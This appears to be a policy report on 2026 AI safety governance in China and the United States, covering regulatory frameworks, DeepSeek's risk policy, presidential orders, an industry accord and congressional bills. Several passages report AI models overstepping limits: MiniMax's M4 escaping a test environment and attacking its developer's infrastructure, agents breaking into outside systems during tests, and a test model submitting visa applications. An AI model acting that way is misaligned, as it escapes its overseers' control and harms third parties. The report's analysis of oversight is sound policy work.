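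The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks that month, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen also warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Cyberattacks using such models are a real worry, but a rule on Chinese developers would do little to prevent them.

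The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 30 times. It calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. However, the only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan also calls for "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence.

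### Who has to obey

Very little of this obliges a company to do anything.

| Document or decision | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No one, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | The state, in general terms |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Officials, through budgets and priorities |
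| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Addressed to developers, with no reported penalty |
| State Council meeting | 29 June 2026 | Ministries, which must work out the details |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Begun July 2026 | No one so far |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability | Autumn 2026 | Courts, when someone sues over a harm |

In an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the framework as guidance, but guidance that regulators can assess a company against. The recommended standard for chatbots has practical force because officials can check a compulsory filing against it. Developers have no equivalent filing on biological weapons or loss of control, so officials have far fewer occasions to assess them against the framework.

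Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, is the only item in the table that the legislature has passed as a statute. It commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety regulation. It does not require a developer to test a model, report an incident or ask permission for a release, and it's hard to see how a company could breach it. AI Safety in China interpreted it as a policy signal that created no new binding duties for developers. Regulators might later cite it as authority for more detailed rules.

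In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They also say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times writes that the guidelines "require" these measures, but it mentions no penalty, and guidelines do not normally carry one. TC260 also attached a risk management framework for agents to the 2026 version of its general framework. The attached framework has the same status as the rest of that document.

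Courts may have more influence over developers than the guidelines do. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion telling judges how to handle harm caused by AI. For software, a victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care on its developer and provider relative to its users. This gives companies a reason to be careful with agents, but liability is a poor defence against a catastrophe, because courts act only after the harm and no developer could compensate all the victims of an epidemic.

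### The missing AI law

A comprehensive AI law could fill these gaps. China's 2017 national AI plan set a 2025 target for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to be prepared for submission to the legislature's Standing Committee.

The 2025 legislative plan dropped the draft AI law and instead promised to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a prominent AI law scholar, argued in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that the change did not make AI legislation any less urgent. Zhang thought the government wanted to coordinate a general AI law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular industries, and noted that bills often drop out of Chinese legislative plans and pass later, as the Stamp Tax Law did. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025), which reports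 Zhang's argument, agrees that China had not given up on regulation, but reads the new wording as a sign that the government was strongly focused on AI development. The two readings are compatible, because a government can intend to pass a law eventually and still prefer not to have one during a boom.

General AI legislation returned to the government's agenda in 2026. In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In the same agenda, the State Council made firmer commitments on other subjects, promising to submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature and to prepare a draft cybercrime law for submission. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations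 meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, describes plans for legislation and for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but identifies no timetable.

It's also unclear whether the law would deal with catastrophic risk. Quan Heng, a member of the legislature, proposed in 2025 to sort AI applications into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups. Sorting by application works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but a general model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous whatever application its developer had in mind, so the law would need separate provisions for the model itself. Scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the specifics to later regulations,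 as *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. Under their proposal, the ministries would still make most of the hard decisions.

### After the State Council meeting of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better rules on AI ethics, testing and certification, and for a tiered system of regulation. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". With such a gate, officials could stop a developer from releasing a model that fails a test.

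The first visible follow-up came two weeks later, when a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in China's chatbot standard, so the ministry may simply be building a better test for the standard's list, which includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet current needs and that the new platform would help companies comply. In July it was still recruiting partners, and the benchmark will be compulsory only if a regulator or a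 law requires it.

TC260 published the third version of its framework in September, and the reports of planned standards followed in November. None of these steps required models to pass a test for the dangers of advanced AI before release. This is only weak evidence against Trivium's prediction, because five months is a short time to design a testing regime. The generative AI rules went from draft to final text in less time, but they built on earlier rules.

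Officials could also be restraining releases informally. The CAC punished Toutiao years before it had a rule on algorithms, and a phone call to a laboratory would leave no public record. However, a company cannot plan for a rule it has never seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. After release, it can't recall a model or make users keep the safety filters it runs on its own service. It will therefore test without those filters any model it plans to release openly (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

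DeepSeek's policy assigns each unreleased model to one of three tiers for each kind of risk, based on how it compares with other developers' models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out the conditions for release. The table uses invented scores for a test of dangerous biological skills, on which the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best model available only through a company's own service scores 80.

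| Score of DeepSeek's model | Tier | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| 70 | L2 | Also analyse risk "red lines", reduce the risks and get the ethics committee's approval |
| 85 | L3 | Also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and keep written records |

If another company releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model with a score of 70 drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as capable as before. A sensible argument for this is that a model adds little danger if people can already download a more capable one. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release would relax the procedure for all of them. The L1 safety assessment would then have to catch any model that was still too dangerous to publish.

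No rule appears to have required DeepSeek's policy as a whole. DeepSeek describes it as an "internal framework", according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). A Beijing academic quoted in the state-run *Global Times* called the recent tightening of security measures at Chinese companies "self-initiated" (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The ethics committee is a partial exception, because MIIT and nine other institutions had told companies in April to set up such committees, and DeepSeek may have created its own partly to comply. The policy's tiers and red lines go beyond that requirement.

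European rules may also have had some influence. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists almost the same four risks. The Chinese reports do not mention this connection, and DeepSeek could have copied an international format without feeling bound by it.

The policy is therefore a voluntary commitment, and DeepSeek can change it at any time. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has, however, let an outside organisation test one of its models. It commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

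Other developers have changed their behaviour too. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. During training and testing, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes, escaped a test environment and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced restrictions as well. This is a large change within a year, since none of China's leading developers had published a safety policy of this kind at the end of 2025. It may reflect what companies found in their own models, pressure from abroad, private advice from officials or a wish to act before regulators do, but the public evidence does not show which.

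### Whether regulators already have the power

China arguably needs no new law. The CAC already requires a security assessment before a chatbot's public launch, and TC260 decides what the recommended tests contain. Without a vote in the legislature, the two bodies could add biological weapons and cyberattacks to the list of 31 risks, and the CAC could require providers to submit a written safety policy with their filing. These changes would cost a large developer little compared with the content tests it already runs. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) likewise describes the mechanism for controlling releases as already in place.

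Regulators have used their existing powers against AI companies. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office announced investigations into three companies. Officials had ordered their generative AI services offline, but the companies put them back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Geopolitechs describes these as the first publicly disclosed penalties of their kind.

China's filing rules miss some of the risks because they apply only to AI services offered to the public in China. MiniMax's model attacked the company's infrastructure before release, when no filing was due. The rules also probably don't cover every release of downloadable model weights, since publishing weights is different from running a chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could address much of the misuse risk with its existing powers, but addressing loss of control inside a laboratory would probably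 require a new rule.

The Asia Society sees a further obstacle, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The government bodies with authority over AI lack the specialist ability to test advanced models. The CAC controls online content and algorithm filing, MIIT handles industrial policy and technical standards, the police and the state security ministry deal with cyber threats, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes can evaluate frontier models, but they have no regulatory authority and cannot order a company to hand one over. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations and does no testing itself.

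Expertise matters more in testing models for dangerous capabilities than in checking their content. Someone who knows Chinese politics can tell whether a chatbot's answer is subversive, but judging whether a model would really help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist and perhaps secret information about weapons. The Asia Society finds no sign that China's technical institutes have links with biosecurity bodies or the police that would let them test models under classified conditions.

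The Asia Society, however, mainly examines why talks between China and the United States might fail even when both leaders want them to succeed, and it finds a similar gap in Washington. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) complained that Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise to earlier talks. Beijing could have been short of experts, or it could equally have wanted to avoid a technical discussion. The analyst suspected the second, and thought China had used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States.

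Domestic regulation can start with less expertise than a negotiation about test results requires. The CAC knew little about algorithms when it began asking companies to file them, and it learned through that process. It could likewise require each developer to publish a safety policy and hire an outside tester, as DeepSeek has just done voluntarily. Officials would struggle to judge the results at first, but they would at least have them. The shortage of expertise is a good explanation for why China has no check that could reliably stop a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for why it doesn't require even basic testing.

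The Asia Society describes China's system for governing AI as "fragmented by design", because Xi has spread responsibility among senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. If so, the leadership could create a single frontier regulator but has preferred to balance power among its subordinates. State capacity then depends partly on how Xi, the one veto player, prefers to rule.

### Growth, salience and the race with the United States

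If China's leadership could impose at least basic duties, the most obvious reason it hasn't is economic growth. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030. The Five-Year Plan is mainly about putting AI to work in the economy, and even the safety framework puts innovation first. Yet the same leaders imposed content rules despite their economic cost. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules and was using TC260's guidance to keep its influence. The following April, the CAC issued binding rules on AI companions. Growth alone does not explain why China regulated emotional dependence on chatbots but not the help they could give with a pathogen.

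The difference in political salience explains more. News apps and chatbots affect the Party's control of information, and scandals over couriers and deepfakes gave officials a public reason to act. Catastrophic risk had no comparable constituency or scandal. In May 2026 a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but the leadership had not made up its mind about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

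There is some evidence that AI risk is salient to China's leaders. The country's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and by the summer of 2026 Xi himself was talking about human control of AI. Salience may have risen too recently to have produced a binding rule. That explanation would be considerably less plausible if another year of such speeches passed without a rule.

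Rivalry with the United States makes China's leaders more reluctant to slow development. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media compared it to the Cold War (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Before meeting Xi later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for discussing incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

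But a government that refuses to pause AI development can still require testing. A biological weapons test might delay a model by weeks, and the CAC already makes companies wait for a filing number. Rivalry is a better explanation for the lack of controls on open weights. In March 2026 Premier Li told the legislature that Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem, and he promised to support it. A rule that could block the release of weights would restrict the part of the industry where the government claims to be ahead, while a testing duty for domestic chatbots would hardly affect that part. If the State Council introduces its testing regime with an exemption for open weights, competition will probably be the main reason.

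## Presidential orders on AI safety in the United States

American presidents have made AI safety policy largely by executive order, without a vote in Congress. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered the largest developers to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Less than 17 months later, he asked the same companies to voluntarily provide early access to their models.

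### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden's Executive Order 14110 dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could help a non-expert make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden's official view therefore covered most of what people mean by catastrophic risk, and the order made part of that view binding.

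The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under one section, the government can demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large developer could easily absorb the fine, but the prison term might worry its executives.

A company training such a model, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the work from theft, and who held the model's weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, but it did not have to pass those tests or ask permission to release the model.

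Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. To see how much computing 10²⁶ operations takes, suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. With 25,000 such chips, the training would take

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

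or about 116 days. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million. No developer was publicly known to have trained a model that large in 2023, so Biden was mainly asking about the next generation.

In January 2024, about 90 days after the order, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to submit reports, including safety test results. That September, the department's export control bureau, which had run a pilot survey, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies, but had not finished it when Biden left office. The government has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders can't judge whether it learned anything it could not have learned through voluntary requests.

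By then the order had become a partisan issue. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump did so within hours of his inauguration, ending the reporting requirement after less than 15 months. A follow-up order three days later, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under the old one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the president's achievements, along with a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

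The voluntary testing in Biden's AI policy outlasted the mandatory reporting. His Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it as the industry's contact for voluntary testing. The agreements probably survived because they required little of the companies and had attracted far less political opposition than the mandatory reporting.

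### The order Trump declined to sign

Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Officials now had a specific danger to plan for, an attack on a bank or a hospital by someone with a similar model.

Trump invited technology executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch him sign an order on advanced models, then cancelled the signing. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that lobbying by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, played a key role in the cancellation.

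The effect of the lobbying is hard to establish. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had considered mandatory reviews of new models and dropped the idea. The directive that Trump declined to sign was apparently already voluntary. Defense One (2026) reports that the requested period of access before public release fell from 90 days in an earlier outline to 30 in the order he signed on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter period as the AI industry's "latest victory".

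However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony. The two texts would still be nearly identical if only the review period had changed from 90 to 30, so the lobbying may have achieved that cut and little else. Or officials may have made the cut before 21 May, in which case Trump signed in June roughly what he had refused in May. The industry seems to have won something in both cases, but the evidence that it gutted the order at the last minute is weak.

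### How the June order works

The full text of Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its process for new models has four steps:

1. **Set the tests.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
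2. **Designate the model.** The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. **Give the government access.** A developer may let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. **Choose partners.** The developer and the government select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

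Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as ending with public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no period between the partners' access and public release, so the public might get the model a week after the partners or six months after.

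The benchmarks measure only hacking ability. A model that could deceive its developers or help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it was mediocre at cyberattacks. Biden's definition included all three dangers. The benchmarks are better than a compute threshold in one respect, because they measure what a model can do instead of estimating it from the amount of training. But a company can calculate its own training compute, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation.

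The June order binds the government but places no new duty on AI developers. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian agencies, and it requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. An agency therefore can't use this order as its authority to block a model, but the clause doesn't remove any power the agency already has under another law. Defense One describes the order more broadly, writing that it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products.

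### A secret framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials presented it to more than a dozen companies at a closed meeting. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the framework covered only closed models, which users can reach only through a company's own service. Officials said they would not seek to test open-weight models for now. After the meeting, it was unclear whether the text was final.

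The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but worried that early access gave the government power to deny or restrict a model's release, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories.

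No public record shows which developers have put a model through the framework. The clearest cases of government influence over releases came before the framework existed. 高 reports that in June the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and officials approved some of those partners individually.

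These cases make "voluntary" hard to interpret. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators made a related complaint. They asked why the White House had restricted Anthropic's exports and wanted public rules instead of its changing instructions. A developer may thus have no legal duty to cooperate but still have good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

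### The September accord

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Duball traces the push for an agreement to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. It runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company promises to:

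1. adopt "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop its models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways";
2. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment through staff with enough authority to act;
3. have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to review the internal and external reports.

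This covers more dangers than the NSA's benchmarks do. It also applies inside the company, where a model can do harm before outsiders have access to it. But the company chooses its auditor, and the accord requires neither the auditor nor the board to publish anything.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, standing beside him, called its commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Johnson's description is legally accurate, since the accord rests on no statute and sets no penalty. A court would probably not treat it as a contract either, since the companies appear to receive nothing in exchange for their promises. A company that falsely told investors or customers it had passed an audit could face a case for deception, but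 one that skipped the audit and admitted it would break no law by doing so.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Report training plans, security and test results | Nothing, but they may offer access | Nothing in law |
| Which models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological data | Above a classified level of hacking ability | The signatories' frontier models |
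| Legal basis for a duty | Defense Production Act | None | None |
| Penalty | Fine or prison | None | None |
| Who can end it | The president | The president | The president or any signatory |

Trump argued that the companies would police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong. This argument has some merit, since the Hugging Face lawsuit relies on existing computer crime law and a serious accident could ruin the developer responsible. However, a company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it can't police a rival whose unreleased models it never sees.

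The accord leaves room for legislation, since "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Duball, Trump still opposed a federal statute, although some members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing.

### From accord to deadlines

Trump also suggested that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson and defence undersecretary Emil Michael. Trump does not appear to have named a separate committee of ten, and the Force's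 four leaders all work for his administration.

The Force's first action concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders warned companies that late notification of such incidents "will not be tolerated", but they cited no new rule that would let them punish it. Michael still had to build the system laboratories would use to report incidents.

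On 15 October the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

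The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to the following, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

| By the end of | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
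| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. The first commitment will change little at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which already had safety teams. An outside audit could matter more, but the companies have agreed only on a date for hiring the auditor, not for finishing the audit.

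### Who would check

CAISI, the government's specialist in testing AI models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about 7% of the cost of the illustrative training run above. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

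More money would not give CAISI the authority it lacks. CAISI depends on agreements with developers for access to their models, and it cannot stop a release if it finds a problem.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Outsiders would struggle to detect such interference because no test results are published. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The move fits Terry Moe's argument that presidents want responsive staff and draw policy into the White House.

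The NSA is a much stronger institution, with deep expertise in hacking. It can test a model against secret knowledge of real vulnerabilities, which a civilian agency may not be able to do. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the classified benchmarks and review window as significant "institutional architecture" behind a voluntary order. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand a model, and hacking expertise helps little in judging biological risk.

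CISA helped design the framework and works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In June it was preparing to hire again after a year of staff cuts, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA is not part of the Super Intelligence Force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

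In November, Clayton took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in addition to running the intelligence community and the Force, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. This concentrates responsibility in one person but does not necessarily add capacity, because Clayton has limited time for AI.

The June order tries to fix the staff shortage through the US Tech Force, a programme begun in late 2025. Nearly 30 companies can place about 1,000 employees in government for two years each, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. That figure is the size of the whole programme, not the number of people testing AI models. The order directed the federal personnel office to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. Recruits from industry would bring skills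 that agencies badly need, but some might have to judge the products of a company they expect to return to.

### Speed and goodwill

The best argument for voluntary access is that it can start before Congress agrees on legislation. Trump signed his order on 2 June and had a framework within 60 days. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent version of Biden's reporting rule and never finished it. Companies can also share a dangerous model under a confidentiality agreement without first arguing about the limits of an agency's powers. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order.

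Yet Biden's compulsory reporting began about as fast, and the government issued its first demands within roughly 90 days. Executive action was quick in both cases because it did not have to go through Congress. Speed is therefore a good reason to prefer a voluntary scheme to waiting for a new statute, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to compelling companies under an existing one. The stronger argument for a voluntary scheme is that companies have little reason to challenge it in court. Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act covered routine oversight of AI, and Trump revoked Biden's order before any court could settle the question.

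Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the June order an important step but said voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He told CGTN (2026) that the government must have the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Without that power, a developer can withdraw from a test that threatens a profitable launch.

The export directive against Anthropic complicates this reply, because it suggests that the president already has some power to block a release. But when that power depends on one person's judgement, companies have little idea how to avoid it, and the public has no assurance that he will use it against a dangerous model from a company he likes. Trump dropped Biden's compulsory reporting because he thought it slowed the industry, and he could drop his own framework for the same reason. Senator Mark Warner,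 a Democrat, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

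## AI safety bills in the United States Congress

A federal law on AI safety would be harder to undo than a presidential order, because repealing it would take another act of Congress. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed one, although members of both parties had worried about AI for years. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that in 2023 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told a new Democratic colleague that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but by September 2026 he was working with a Democrat on a bill about biological and nuclear risks.

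Congress can pass AI laws when its members want to. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which the House passed 409 to 2, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But that harm was easy to define, and the law requires little of the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Where a bill can die

On paper a bill needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. In practice more people can stop it:

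| Stage | Who can stop the bill | What it takes to get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, who can decline to schedule a vote | Usually the chair's consent |
| House floor | The majority's leaders, who set the agenda | Their consent, or a petition signed by 218 members |
| Senate floor | 41 of the 100 senators, by refusing to end debate | 60 votes |
| Senate shortcut (unanimous consent) | Any one senator | No objection from anyone |
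| Agreement between the chambers | Either chamber | Both must pass the same text |
| President | The president, by veto | Two-thirds of both chambers |

Bills also lapse if they have not become law when a Congress ends, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and its AI testers, so he has had unusual influence over AI safety bills. He blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. He also scheduled a committee session to amend and vote on a frontier AI bill (a markup) before the August 2026 recess, but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

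Every bill, including the Take It Down Act, faces these hurdles, so they cannot by themselves explain why frontier safety bills fail. But they let opponents stop a bill at a single hurdle, without needing a majority.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The biggest fight in Congress over AI in 2025 was about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local AI regulation for ten years. They put the ban in a budget bill, which a procedure called reconciliation allows the Senate to pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes.

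Andrews describes how the moratorium failed in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images. Less than a day later, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

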